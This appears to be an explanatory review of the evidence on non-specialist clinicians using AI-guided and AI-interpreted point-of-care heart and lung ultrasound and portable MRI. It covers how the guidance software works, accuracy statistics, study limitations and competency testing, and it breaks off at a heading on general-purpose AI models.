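# Can clinicians without specialist training safely act on AI-read portable ultrasound and MRI?

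## What the scanners and the software do, and what it means to act on a result

Point-of-care ultrasound is ultrasound that the clinician treating a patient performs at the bedside, usually to answer one question, such as whether fluid has collected in the lungs. Until recently, the clinician had to know both where to place the probe and how to read the image. Manufacturers now supply software that guides the user through the scan and, in some products, reports a finding. Portable MRI uses a brain scanner on wheels that can be brought to the patient's bed. Both technologies make imaging more accessible to front-line clinicians (nurses, midwives, health workers and doctors without specialist training in taking or reading the scan), but treating a patient based on a scan is a separate step from obtaining it.

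*Successful use of point-of-care ultrasound for an elderly patient with heart failure* (Kato, Svantesson and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from a Swedish primary care centre. An 80-year-old man came to a nurse-led clinic short of breath. He had heart failure, in which fluid backs up into the lungs and legs, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which narrows the airways. Either could explain his breathlessness, but the treatments differ. Diuretics drain fluid and inhalers open the airways, and the inhaler he was using can worsen heart failure. He had gained 5 kg in two months, his legs were swollen and he could not breathe comfortably lying flat. The clinic had no cardiologist at hand, and nobody ran the blood test that helps identify heart failure. The nurse put a handheld probe to his chest and saw B-lines, bright vertical streaks that indicate fluid in the lung, and a widened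 vein leading into the heart. She concluded that his heart failure had worsened and raised his diuretic from 80 to 120 mg a day. Two weeks later he was breathing more easily and the B-lines had gone.

The nurse read that scan herself, without software, after a four-hour training session with a cardiologist. One good outcome is also weak evidence that the scan helped, since in those two weeks the man weighed himself daily, drank no alcohol and took his medicines as prescribed. But suppose a nurse without that training had held the probe, and software had displayed "fluid in the lungs" on the screen. What would have to be true for the extra 40 mg to be a sensible decision?

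### How the images form

An ultrasound probe sends short pulses of very high-pitched sound into the body and records the echoes. Sound bounces back where one kind of tissue meets another, and the machine works out the depth from the delay. Sound travels through the body at roughly 1.5 km per second, so an echo from 10 cm down returns after about 130 millionths of a second. The machine draws stronger echoes as brighter dots and builds them up, line by line, into a moving picture of one thin slice of the body. Bone and air stop most of the sound, so the user has to find gaps between the ribs and work around the lungs.

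An ultrasound image shows whichever slice of the body the probe points at. Tilting the probe a few degrees too far produces a slice that misses the tip of the heart, which can make a weak heart appear to pump better than it does. The image may still look normal to a beginner. For this reason, Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, calls ultrasound the most operator-dependent of the cross-sectional methods, which show the body in slices. Training reduces the differences between users but doesn't eliminate them. In *Point-of-care ultrasound improves the diagnosis of heart failure in patients with dyspnea*, Kiss-Kovács, Morvai-Illés and colleagues (2026) trained four Hungarian general practitioners on the same short course. Three of them then agreed well with a cardiologist about whether a patient's heart was pumping weakly, with kappa values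 between 0.72 and 0.88 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). The fourth reached 0.32, but that estimate is imprecise, so chance may explain some of the gap.

Even with software guidance, readings can still depend on who holds the probe. In *Diagnosing Sarcopenia with AI-Aided Ultrasound (DINOSAUR)*, a small pilot of software-guided muscle ultrasound, the experienced user tended to get higher readings than the novice, possibly because they pressed the probe against the skin differently.

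In MRI, a magnet aligns some of the hydrogen nuclei in the body's water and fat, a radio pulse knocks them out of alignment, and they give off a faint radio signal as they recover. Additional magnetic fields, which vary across the head, make the signal's frequency depend on where it comes from, and a computer uses the frequencies to reconstruct a picture. The operator positions the patient and picks a scanning programme but does not steer the slice by hand, so MRI depends much less on manual skill than ultrasound does. Weak signal limits a portable scanner. Its magnet has a strength of 0.064 tesla, compared with 1.5 to 3 tesla in hospital machines, and a weaker magnet produces a fainter signal relative to the noise.

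### Three jobs for the software

Software may guide the scan, improve the image or interpret it. One product can do several of these, and advertisers tend to call them all AI without distinguishing between them.

Some software improves the image. In ultrasound, it can adjust brightness and depth automatically, which *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted POCUS* (Kapoor, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) lists among the aids for novices. In portable MRI, it can reconstruct a picture from a weak signal. The US rule for image-processing software, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050*, assumes that a "trained practitioner" will interpret the images.

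Guiding the scan means telling the user how to move the probe and when the picture is good enough. Caption Health's Cardiac Guidance is a typical example. According to clearance documents from the US device regulator (FDA, 2025), the program shows a meter of the clip's expected quality, gives instructions for moving the probe, and records automatically when it predicts that a clip is of diagnostic quality, meaning good enough for an expert to answer the clinical question. If no clip reaches that standard, the user can save the best one so far, so a saved clip is not necessarily adequate.

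Interpretation turns the images into a measurement or a finding, such as an ejection fraction (the share of its blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat), a gestational age, or fluid in the lungs.

eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, lists image processing, detection and diagnosis, and acquisition guidance as separate types of device. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025) requires guidance software to carry a warning that only qualified medical professionals are to interpret the images. It lists delay, a longer examination and unnecessary further procedures as the risks specific to such software. It does not include wrong diagnosis, which makes sense because the software does not make diagnoses.

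Research results need the same separation. In the best-known guidance study, nurses new to heart ultrasound obtained adequate images for the main questions in 98.8% of patients, but as Elnaeem points out, a panel of experts judged whether the images were adequate. The study did not measure whether anyone reached the right diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* (Campbell, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) instead tested software that read handheld heart scans of 867 people with suspected heart failure. Accredited sonographers or cardiologists took all of those scans.

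Neither study tested whether a novice with guidance and automated interpretation will get the right answer, and there is reason to doubt it. In Glasgow, expert readers could work out an ejection fraction from handheld scans 76% of the time on average, while the software could do so from the same scans 61% of the time. A scan that is good enough for an expert may be too poor for the software, so even if every novice scan were rated "adequate", we would not know how many the software could read.

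### From scan to action

Kapoor and colleagues describe bedside ultrasound as acquisition, interpretation and decision, all done together and often by one clinician. Combining them is a burden, but it is also a safeguard, because a doctor who struggled to find the heart knows to distrust the picture. Once software takes over part of the work, the result no longer comes with that knowledge, and six separate things have to go right.

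The clinician has to obtain a usable scan, and a person or software has to read it correctly. The clinician then has to understand the result, including a blank or an "unable to assess", which is easily mistaken for a normal result. They also have to notice if the reading is wrong. In the Swedish case, ordinary signs would have helped, because swollen legs and 5 kg of weight gain would not have fit a report of dry lungs. The clinician then has to choose an action, in this case a dose. Over the years, they also have to keep enough skill to work when the software fails or is unavailable.

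Failures early in the sequence are usually easy to see, because the scan takes too long or the image is blurred. Later failures are harder to notice. Elnaeem observes that wrong automated measurements are dangerous because they look plausible, and Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, add that bedside results reach clinicians who may lack the experience to disagree with them. Their warning carries some extra weight because Kumar works for a company in the field. *Diagnostic Tests for Stage B Heart Failure*, a review, advises against relying on automated measurements from handheld scanners without adequate training, which would rule out many of the users who could benefit most from the tools.

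Even a correct reading that the user understands does not settle what to do. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a tool that estimates gestational age from blind sweeps, in which the user moves the probe along fixed paths without looking for anything. According to the record in Innolitics' *Butterfly Gestational Age Tool* (2026), the output is "not intended to be used for prenatal management and/or delivery planning". The tool's stated use therefore excludes the main purposes for which a midwife would want a gestational age.

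### Measuring accuracy

Every accuracy figure depends on a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that researchers treat as the truth. In the Hungarian study, the standard was the judgement of a cardiologist who did not know the general practitioners' findings and used a full heart ultrasound, a blood test and an examination. The cardiologist also left B-lines out of the criteria so that the general practitioners' test would not be checked against itself. Even so, a reference standard can be unreliable. In Glasgow, two human readers' ejection fractions differed more from each other than from the software's.

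The Hungarian figures show the common measures at work. The doctors examined 102 patients with new breathlessness and no obvious cause, wrote down whether they suspected heart failure, then scanned and wrote down their view again. No AI took part. The percentages that Kiss-Kovács and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

| Measure | Question | Before scanning | After scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
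| Sensitivity | Of the 68 patients with heart failure, how many did the doctors flag? | 58 (85%) | 59 (87%) |
| Specificity | Of the 34 without it, how many did they clear? | 13 (38%) | 30 (88%) |
| Positive predictive value | Of those flagged, how many had it? | 58 of 79 (73%) | 59 of 63 (94%) |
| Negative predictive value | Of those cleared, how many were free of it? | 13 of 23 (57%) | 30 of 39 (77%) |

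Almost the whole gain is in specificity. False alarms fell from 21 to 4, while missed cases went only from 10 to 9.

To act on a result, a clinician needs the predictive values, which vary between clinics because they depend on how common the condition is. Two in three of the Hungarian patients had heart failure, but Kiss-Kovács and colleagues cite a rate of 15.7% among people aged 65 or older who get breathless on exertion and have no earlier diagnosis. If the doctors' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in that group, a positive result would be right about 58% of the time instead of 94%, and a negative result about 97% instead of 77%.

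Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is most misleading when a condition is rare. Campbell and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.93 for detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less. About 6% of their patients had a heart that weak, so a program that labelled every heart normal would have been about as accurate. The software's sensitivity was 0.61, so it missed roughly four in ten of the weak hearts it measured. Its positive predictive value was 0.50, so half of its positive results were wrong.

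For measurements, the usual accuracy figure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction. Errors of +3, −6 and +3 points average out to zero, but their mean absolute error is 4. Kumar and Blaivas report that EchoNet-Dynamic, a research program that estimates ejection fraction, had a mean absolute error of 4.1 percentage points in the original test and 6.0 on outside data. An error of six points hardly matters when the true ejection fraction is 65%, but at 43% it can put the estimate below the 40% threshold that helps determine the choice of drugs.

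### Safe compared with what?

A scan that a front-line clinician takes and acts on can look safe or unsafe on the same evidence, depending on what it is compared with. Researchers compare it with a specialist's scan, an unaided front-line clinician's judgement, or no scan at all.

Measured against the cardiologist's judgement, the Hungarian doctors were wrong about 31 of 102 patients before scanning and 13 after. This was a large improvement, but a cardiology department would not hand over its work even at the lower error rate.

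Makers often say their tools match specialists. Butterfly Network, which makes the pregnancy-dating tool, says its results equal a sonographer's measurements, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Butterfly Network's gestational age ultrasound AI tool*. That is a demanding standard if the evidence supports the claim, but the comparison does not show how much the tool would improve decisions in a clinic without a sonographer.

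A modest success rate can be worthwhile where the alternative is no scan. Wright, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, gave guidance software to ten beginners in rural and remote Australian communities, who obtained a complete set of usable heart views for 81 of 181 patients. Four of the communities had no sonographer. Wright and colleagues judge the method suitable for occasional use where no sonographer is available, but not yet as a routine replacement for one.

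The claim that a scan is better than nothing still needs checking, because clinicians without a scan can act on other signs. The Swedish nurse might well have raised the dose based on the weight and swelling alone. A scan can also make a diagnosis worse by leading a clinician to drop a correct suspicion. In Hungary, the doctors changed their minds about 30 patients after scanning. They added seven cases of heart failure that they had missed and withdrew the suspicion from 23 people, six of whom did have heart failure, judging by the counts.

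## Getting a usable scan of the heart or lungs

Clinicians look at the heart through a few gaps between the ribs and lungs, called windows. The parasternal window is beside the breastbone. The apical window is lower on the left, over the tip of the heart, and the subcostal window is just below the ribs. Each window gives several standard slices, or views, and the user moves between them by sliding, tilting or turning the probe. Acquisition guidance is meant to help a beginner find those views.

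### How guidance works

Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, tested Caption Health's guidance software with eight nurses who had never used ultrasound. According to their supplement, fifteen sonographers scanned people of different builds, producing more than five million data points that linked the probe's position to the image. Experts then added about 500,000 labels that rated images and suggested how to move the probe to improve them. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) trained on this data learned to judge an image and estimate how far the probe is from the best position.

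No sensor tracks the probe, so the program has only the live image to go on. For each view, the scan runs like this:

1. The screen shows where on the chest to put the probe and an example of the view to aim for.
2. The user moves the probe and watches a quality meter, which rises as the probe gets closer to the ideal position and angle.
3. When the program recognises the anatomy, it adds a specific instruction, such as to rotate the probe slowly counter-clockwise. It has 81 of these and updates its advice ten times a second.
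4. When the meter passes a threshold, the program starts recording, and it keeps the clip if the user holds the view for at least two seconds.
5. If two minutes pass without such a clip, the program offers to save the best two seconds so far.

The developers set a strict threshold so that the program would accept few bad clips, but it also rejects some good ones. A bigger weakness for beginners is that the program gives specific instructions only once it recognises something. A user who starts in the wrong place has only the meter and the example picture when help would be most useful. In *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of guidance tools, Huh and Park (2026) want researchers to report how a program chooses its instructions and how confident it must be before giving them, because both affect how much users over-rely on it.

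A single image of the heart shows roughly where the probe is, because the heart has a complicated three-dimensional shape. A lung examination involves checking several areas of the chest for typical features, so the guidance works differently. Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence–guided lung ultrasound by nonexperts*, tested software that takes the user through eight zones and labels landmarks on the live image, such as rib shadows and the bright line at the lung's surface. The user tries to match these landmarks to an example picture. The program also does some interpretation, automatically recording B-lines that stay on the screen for half a second and marking them on a summary page.

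### Results in hospitals

In the 2021 study, eight nurses each scanned 30 patients who were due for a heart scan at one of two American hospitals. Wright and colleagues report that the nurses first had an hour of teaching and did nine practice scans. Five cardiologists then judged whether each scan was good enough to answer four main questions. They found 98.8% of scans good enough to assess the size and pumping of the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) and to check for fluid around the heart, and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

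The large vein that returns blood from the lower body was much harder to capture, and only 57.5% of scans showed it well enough to judge its size. This matters for front-line use because a widened vein was one of the two ultrasound signs on which the Swedish nurse based the decision.

Wright and colleagues misquote some of these results in their table of earlier research. They report that 95.2% of scans were good enough to judge the tricuspid valve, which lies between the heart's two right-hand chambers, but the supplement gives 83.3%. The higher figure is how often the cardiologists reached the same conclusion from the nurse's scan and from a sonographer's scan of the same patient. It includes only patients whose valve they could judge on both scans.

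A high agreement rate can also hide missed findings when most patients are normal. The cardiologists agreed about the size of the left ventricle in 95.7% of patients. But of the 27 patients whose ventricle looked enlarged on the sonographer's scan, the cardiologists called eight normal from the nurse's scan. Some of this disagreement would probably also have occurred between two sonographers' scans. But Narang and colleagues had counted all these scans as good enough to judge, which is a reason not to assume that a nurse's adequate scan is equivalent to a sonographer's.

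*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) followed much the same design with different software and a handheld probe. Eight nurses in Bordeaux and New York had half a day of training, practised on up to nine patients and then scanned 30 each. All 240 scans were good enough for the four main questions, and 78.3% were good enough to judge the vein. A scan took 23.6 minutes on average. DESKi, which makes the software, paid for the study and employed four of its authors. No nurses scanned without guidance, so the study cannot show how much the guidance contributed.

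The perfect score applies to whole examinations. About 90% of the 2,400 individual views the nurses tried to record were of diagnostic quality, judging by the counts for each view. An examination can still be usable if a few views fail, because an expert can usually judge the left ventricle from more than one view.

The way a clip was recorded was a good guide to its quality. Clips were of diagnostic quality 99.7% of the time when the software recorded automatically, 93.9% when the nurse saved the best clip so far, and 40.5% when she gave up on both and pressed record herself. Manual recordings made up only 11.3% of the clips but about four-fifths of the inadequate ones. Nurses would have recorded manually on the most difficult patients, so the manual button probably didn't cause the poor images, but reviewers can still check those clips first.

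Students have also done well. DAIC's *Peer-Reviewed Study* (2026), which carries an announcement by the software company UltraSight, describes students who scanned 496 patients after four hours of training. Their scans took a median of four minutes, and images were adequate in 97.4% of cases with expert analysis and 95% with automated interpretation. *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography* (Schissel, Trotzky and colleagues, 2026) followed nine novices who recorded six views in each of 159 patients after eight hours of training. Experts gave 97.7% of the images at least 3 on a five-point scale, the usual threshold for diagnostic quality. Every novice averaged at least 3, so by that measure they had little left to learn. Schissel and colleagues drew their data from a larger trial, but the different training times are a reason not to treat the two sets of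 results as one.

For the lungs, Baloescu and colleagues report that 98.3% of 176 guided scans were of diagnostic quality, with no statistically significant difference from experts scanning the same patients unaided. Four physicians who already knew lung ultrasound did 38 of the scans, while nurses, medical assistants, a phlebotomist and a pharmacy technician did the rest. Including the physicians can't have raised the success rate much, because only three scans failed, and even if non-physicians did all three, their rate would be about 98%. The users' training is a more serious limitation. Each had two and a half hours of supervised practice, and Baloescu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not resemble the average novice.

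### Results in rural clinics

The ten users in Wright and colleagues' study had two half-days of training, then expert feedback if their clinic asked for it. They obtained diagnostic-quality parasternal images in 131 of 181 patients (72%) and diagnostic-quality apical images in 99 (55%). The article's closing summary gives 78% and 52%, which do not match these counts. Only 81 patients (45%) had enough good views from both windows for a complete study.

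Larger patients were harder to scan through the apical window. Wright and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.16 for each extra square metre of body surface area, but few adults differ by that much. For a difference of 0.3 m², about the standard deviation among these patients, the odds of success fall by roughly 40%, which would reduce a 55% success rate to about 41%. Sound weakens as it passes through tissue, and a larger chest usually puts more tissue between the probe and the heart. Size had no clear effect on scans through the parasternal window.

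Patients with high blood pressure had worse images in both windows, and their odds of a complete study were about a third of those for other patients. The reason isn't obvious, since high blood pressure does not block ultrasound. It may be a proxy for age or chest shape, because the adjusted analyses accounted only for sex, body size and user characteristics.

Doctors' scans also had almost four times the odds of being complete, and scans from a user's eleventh onwards had nearly three times the odds of earlier ones. However, two doctors did 110 of the 181 scans, so the effects of profession and practice are hard to separate. The analysis also treated every scan as separate evidence. If one doctor with a talent for scanning did 100 scans, they would count as 100 pieces of evidence that doctors are better, even though they all came from one person.

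Wright and colleagues then fitted a model in which each user had their own underlying success rate, and both effects vanished. The estimated effect for doctors was reversed, with an odds ratio of 0.47, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.10 to 2.21. With only ten users, the study can't rule out that practice helps a good deal. But its evidence for a learning curve is much weaker than the abstract suggests, and this weakens the resulting advice to concentrate scanning in a few "super users".

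PANACEA-HF, which trains nurses in Australian general practices to scan people at high risk of heart failure, offers another hint that practice helps. In early figures from the maker of its software, covering the first 300 patients, the share of failed scans fell from 16% in the first 50 patients to zero in the last 50, and the share of complete automated reports rose from 26% to 68%. Eight nurses trained over six months, but only four went on to screen patients independently, so some of the improvement may come from weaker users dropping out.

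Good results outside hospitals seem possible with enough training. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* describes a community screening programme in which four novices trained for four weeks. They captured all three required views in 88% of their first 400 or so cases and in 92% after that.

### Does guidance help the person holding the probe?

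None of these studies compared the same user with and without guidance. Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice*, users, did. They asked 14 novices, mostly first-year emergency medicine residents, and ten more experienced residents to record one apical view of three volunteers, once with guidance and once without, in random order. The novices had only 20 minutes of teaching. Reviewers who did not know which clips had guidance checked them against three criteria:

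| Share of clips that met the criterion | Novices, no guidance | Novices, guidance | Experienced, no guidance | Experienced, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All essential structures visible | 59% | 57% | 67% | 87% |
| Correct slice through the heart | 17% | 26% | 37% | 60% |
| Probe properly placed | 39% | 43% | 73% | 73% |

Guidance had no statistically significant effect on the novices' images and nearly doubled their median time, from 75 to 136 seconds. Experienced users were significantly better at getting the correct slice with guidance. Lenning and colleagues suspect that the novices lacked the hand skills to carry out the instructions. That seems plausible, since "tilt slightly" is of little use to someone who tilts too far and loses the picture. But with only about 40 pairs of novice clips, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

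Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, got a more encouraging result by giving novices time to practise. They randomly assigned 38 hospital residents to carry a handheld scanner for two weeks, with or without guidance. When the residents then scanned a volunteer with a different device, those who had practised with guidance took a median of 151 seconds, compared with 267 for the others, and got better images. They had recorded only about five uses each. Guidance may therefore be more useful for learning to scan than for improving a novice's first attempts.

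A clip can meet the usual quality threshold, a score of at least 3 out of 5, and still show the wrong slice, which can hide a weak heart. Lenning and colleagues say that a clip showing all the essential structures would score at least 3. In their table, 57% of the novices' guided clips met that threshold but only 26% showed the correct slice, so at least half of the passing clips showed the wrong one.

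### Why the rural results were worse

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. Wright and colleagues required good views from both windows, while the hospital studies' headline figures measured whether experts could answer particular questions. *A machine learning algorithm supports ultrasound-naïve novices*, an earlier study of 19 first-semester medical students, shows how such a rule lowers the success rate. Wright and colleagues report that the students succeeded with individual views 58% to 86% of the time, but got all three views in only 44% of scans, close to the 45% in rural Australia. The rule can't explain the whole gap, however. With the same threshold of 3, Trost's nurses got a usable apical four-chamber view in 96% of patients, while no apical view in Wright's clinics succeeded more than 80% of the time. One sonographer scored all the rural scans, and a second reader agreed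 with her only moderately, so strict marking may explain some of the remaining difference.

Equipment is unlikely to explain the difference. Wright's users had Caption Health software on a Terason scanner, as in the 2021 hospital study, although the scanner model was slightly different. Trost's nurses, who used a handheld probe, did better.

Differences between the patients could favour either study. A quarter of the rural patients were obese, compared with a third of those in the 2021 study, so obesity does not explain the gap. But Wright and colleagues report that the 2021 study excluded people who could not lie flat, so the breathless man in the Swedish clinic might not have qualified. Trost and colleagues recruited no one from emergency departments or intensive care. Results from willing patients with a hospital appointment may not apply to acutely ill patients.

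That leaves training and support, which seem to me to explain the most, though no trial has tested this directly.

The hospital nurses practised on about nine patients before their results counted, then scanned 30 more. In rural Australia, the eight users who were not doctors did 71 scans in the whole study, about nine each. Working in a hospital does not make up for a lack of practice. Wright and Lenning both cite a study by Mears and colleagues in which neurology staff had a ten-minute introduction to Caption Health's software and then scanned patients with acute brain injury. Only about 63% of those scans were good enough to judge the left ventricle. Such patients are often hard to position, so lack of practice may not fully explain that result either.

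### Before a user scans alone

Huh and Park warn against judging competence by the number of scans someone has done, because people learn at very different speeds. A service should check the quality of their scans instead. *Nurse-led home-based detection of cardiac dysfunction by ultrasound*, a Tunisian pilot study, did this with seven nurses. Each had a day of training, did five to 15 practice examinations, and could join the study after three consecutive examinations of sufficient quality.

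Requiring three usable scans in a row is a lenient test when someone has 15 attempts. A nurse who gets a usable scan only half the time would have about a two-in-three chance of passing. Requiring 18 usable scans out of 20 would work much better, because that nurse would pass about one test in 5,000, while a nurse who succeeds 95% of the time would pass 92% of tests. Twenty reviewed scans are a lot to ask of a small clinic, but the reviewer can work off-site, as the reader who made Wright and colleagues' cardiac measurements did.

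The test scans should include larger patients and people who struggle to lie flat, if the service expects to see them. The reviewer should check that each clip shows the correct slice and approve users for particular views. Someone who reliably gets the parasternal long-axis view but struggles with apical views can still do useful work. Wright and colleagues note that this view alone is enough to estimate the ejection fraction and the size of the left atrium. The view does not show enough of the heart muscle to investigate suspected coronary disease.

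After approval, an expert should keep reviewing a sample of each user's scans and every clip the user recorded manually. The service should also count failed attempts, because reviewing only saved scans would overrate a user who gives up on difficult patients.

When a scan is unusable, the user can reposition the patient, try another window or ask a colleague for help. If that fails, the user should record "no result" and list the questions that remain unanswered. The same applies to a lung scan that skipped some zones, since there may be fluid in the unscanned zones. A stable patient then needs a full scan from a specialist. This follow-up is especially important because, in rural Australia, failed scans were more common in people with high blood pressure, who are also more likely to develop heart failure.

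A severely breathless patient cannot wait for repeated scanning attempts. Scans in the rural clinics took a median of 17 minutes, and some took far longer. The service should set a time limit, after which the clinician stops scanning and decides on treatment from the examination, the history and any other available tests.

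## Judging the software's reading of a heart or lung scan

Automated interpretation starts from a saved clip. For the heart, the main result is usually an ejection fraction, and for the lungs it is a label for a pattern, such as B-lines or a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). Software produces these results in different ways and makes different kinds of mistake.

### How software estimates an ejection fraction

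The software finds the frames in which the left ventricle is fullest and emptiest, and traces the inside of the chamber in each. Kumar and Blaivas call this tracing segmentation, because the program classifies each pixel as part of the chamber or not. The software then estimates a volume from each flat outline, commonly by treating the chamber as a stack of thin round discs whose widths come from the outline. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the full chamber that is pumped out with each beat. A chamber that holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml after contracting has pumped out 48 ml, an ejection fraction of 40%.

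A disc's volume depends on the square of its width, so a small tracing error causes a larger error in volume. If the software draws the contracted chamber 5% too narrow, 72 ml becomes 65 ml and the ejection fraction rises from 40% to 46%. If it draws both frames 5% too narrow, the errors cancel out and the ejection fraction stays at 40%, so consistent tracing matters more than exact tracing. Neither can correct for a clip that shows the wrong slice of the heart.

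The students in *Empowering Medical Students* used a program that calculates the ejection fraction from the apical four-chamber view alone, and the software in *Artificial intelligence assessment of valvular disease and ventricular function* also needs a good image from that view. But beginners in rural Australia had more trouble with the apical window. A clinic whose nurses reliably get only parasternal views would need software that can read those.

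Even an accurate ejection fraction can miss heart problems, because many people with heart failure have a normal one, and a section of the heart wall can barely move while the figure for the whole chamber stays normal. When experts read the novices' images in *Artificial intelligence in breaking the learning curve for echocardiography*, agreement was 99.4% for ruling out a weak left ventricle but only 80.7% for abnormal wall movement.

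### How software recognises lung patterns

Air reflects nearly all sound, so a lung scan consists mostly of artefacts, patterns that do not correspond to structures at that depth. Nazarian, Sinnige and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in bedside imaging*, describe the main ones. A healthy lung produces A-lines, horizontal echoes of the lung's surface that repeat down the screen. Three or more B-lines in a front or side zone are abnormal, and in worse cases they merge into broad bands called confluent B-lines. A pleural effusion usually appears as a uniform black area. Consolidated lung, which has lost its air to pneumonia or another disease, looks solid, much like liver.

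B-lines appear when fluid or scarring thickens the thin partitions inside the lung. A nurse who takes them to mean heart failure can therefore be wrong even when the software has detected them correctly.

*AI Enhances Lung Ultrasound Interpretation Across Clinicians with Varying Expertise Levels* (2025) describes how a commercial program made by Exo looks for effusion and consolidation. The program outlines suspicious areas in every frame, while a separate model locates the diaphragm, kidney, and liver or spleen. It then discards any outline that is implausibly placed relative to those organs. If even one frame still has a valid outline, the program labels the whole clip positive and draws a box around the finding in the frame where it is largest.

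The single-frame rule helps catch a small effusion that is visible for only part of a breath, but it also lets one bad frame cause a false alarm. The position check should remove some of those alarms if the organs are in view, but Nazarian and colleagues note that effusion software performs poorly when landmarks are unclear. B-lines cause a different problem because their edges are blurred. Nazarian and colleagues cite a program that agreed with experts on 88% of B-line findings but was worse at telling isolated lines from confluent ones.

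### Accuracy on lung scans

The 2025 study tested whether Exo's program helps people read clips that someone else has recorded. Fourteen readers each scored 374 clips without the software and, four weeks later, scored them again with its boxes on the screen. Five were experts and seven were residents or physicians who already used lung ultrasound. Only two were novices, both medical students whom the researchers had taught to recognise the relevant findings.

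| | Readers alone | Readers with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion: sensitivity | 77.3% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| Effusion: specificity | 91.7% | 92.9% | 91.2% |
| Consolidation or collapse: sensitivity | 70.7% | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Consolidation or collapse: specificity | 85.8% | 89.5% | 94.5% |

The readers found many more abnormalities with the software, and the small rises in specificity could be due to chance. The students improved the most and finished about as accurate as the experts, but we can't conclude much about novices in general from two people.

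Surprisingly, the software alone (last column) did better on consolidation than the readers who had its help, which suggests that they sometimes rejected correct boxes. The comparison is rough because the software's percentages do not quite fit 374 clips and may come from the larger set of 465 from which the researchers drew them. The software may also have had an advantage because the researchers judged accuracy against expert readings of the same clips, and developers usually train such programs to reproduce expert readings.

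The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers left out clips of poor quality, and about half of the clips they chose were abnormal. Every reader worked without the software first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Exo supplied the software, paid the publication costs and employs at least one author.

The study by Phung, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Clinical benefit of AI-assisted lung ultrasound in a resource-limited intensive care unit*, came closer to ordinary use. They built a tool that labels five patterns (A-lines, B-lines, confluent B-lines, consolidation and effusion) while the clinician scans. In Vietnam, 57 non-expert clinicians first tried it on clips experts had recorded from patients with dengue shock or septic shock. With the tool, their average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 82.9%, but their accuracy on ordinary B-lines fell from 63% to 59%. Phung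 and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to confusion with confluent B-lines, because the tool often showed both labels for the same clip and the clinician had to choose.

Fourteen of these clinicians then scanned patients with dengue shock themselves. Their accuracy was 68.1% without the tool and 93.4% with it, measured against an expert who scanned the same patient within two hours. This is evidence about non-experts who both take and read the scan, but the 312 clips came from only seven patients, and clips from one patient tend to look alike. Only two clips showed ordinary B-lines, the one pattern that clinicians had read less accurately with the tool. In the earlier test, B-lines had made up a fifth of the clips. The higher accuracy at the bedside may therefore be partly due to an easier mix of patterns.

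With the tool, clinicians' median confidence also rose from 3 to 4 on a four-point scale, and they took 5 seconds instead of 12 to read a clip. Faster, more confident reading is welcome if the label is right, but it leaves the clinician less time to notice a wrong one.

### Accuracy on heart scans

The best recent evidence on complete beginners comes from *Smarter FoCUS*, by Kane, Borgeson and colleagues, in which students scanned 496 patients after four hours of training. The study compared the results with a full heart ultrasound of each patient. Twenty-eight patients (5.6%) had an ejection fraction below 40%. Software from the Mayo Clinic read every scan, and experts reviewed the 15.1% that it called abnormal or could not interpret. This combined process had a sensitivity of 96.2%, a specificity of 95.4%, a positive predictive value of 54.3% and a negative predictive value of 99.8%.

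These results come from software with expert backup, so a clinic without that backup cannot expect the same results. The percentages fit 25 weak hearts found out of 26, not 28. The other two patients probably had scans that nobody could read. If we count them as missed, sensitivity falls to 89%. The positive predictive value corresponds to 25 correct results out of 46, so nearly half of the people flagged did not have the condition, even after expert review. That may be acceptable for screening, since the next step is a full scan.

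Scientist Live's version of an announcement from UltraSight, which makes the guidance software, is titled *Peer-Reviewed Study Demonstrates AI-Guided Cardiac Ultrasound Acquisition by Novice Users*. It gives the specificity and negative predictive value but omits the positive predictive value, which makes the results look better. The negative predictive value was 99.8%, but it would have been 94.4% if every patient had simply been called normal.

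Kane and colleagues repeated the exercise in 344 more patients and reported a sensitivity of 100%. If the share of patients with weak hearts was the same as before, there were about 19 of them, and detecting all 19 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 82%.

An earlier study, *Diagnostic accuracy of point-of-care ultrasound with artificial intelligence-assisted assessment*, had the device calculate the ejection fraction at the bedside. The device's results agreed with a full heart ultrasound at least as well when novices held the probe (208 scans) as when experienced users did (216 scans). For detecting an ejection fraction below 50%, sensitivity was 92.8% and specificity was 92.3%. Sensitivity dropped to 78.1% for ejection fractions below 30%, so the device put more than a fifth of the weakest hearts in a milder category.

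### General-purpose AI models

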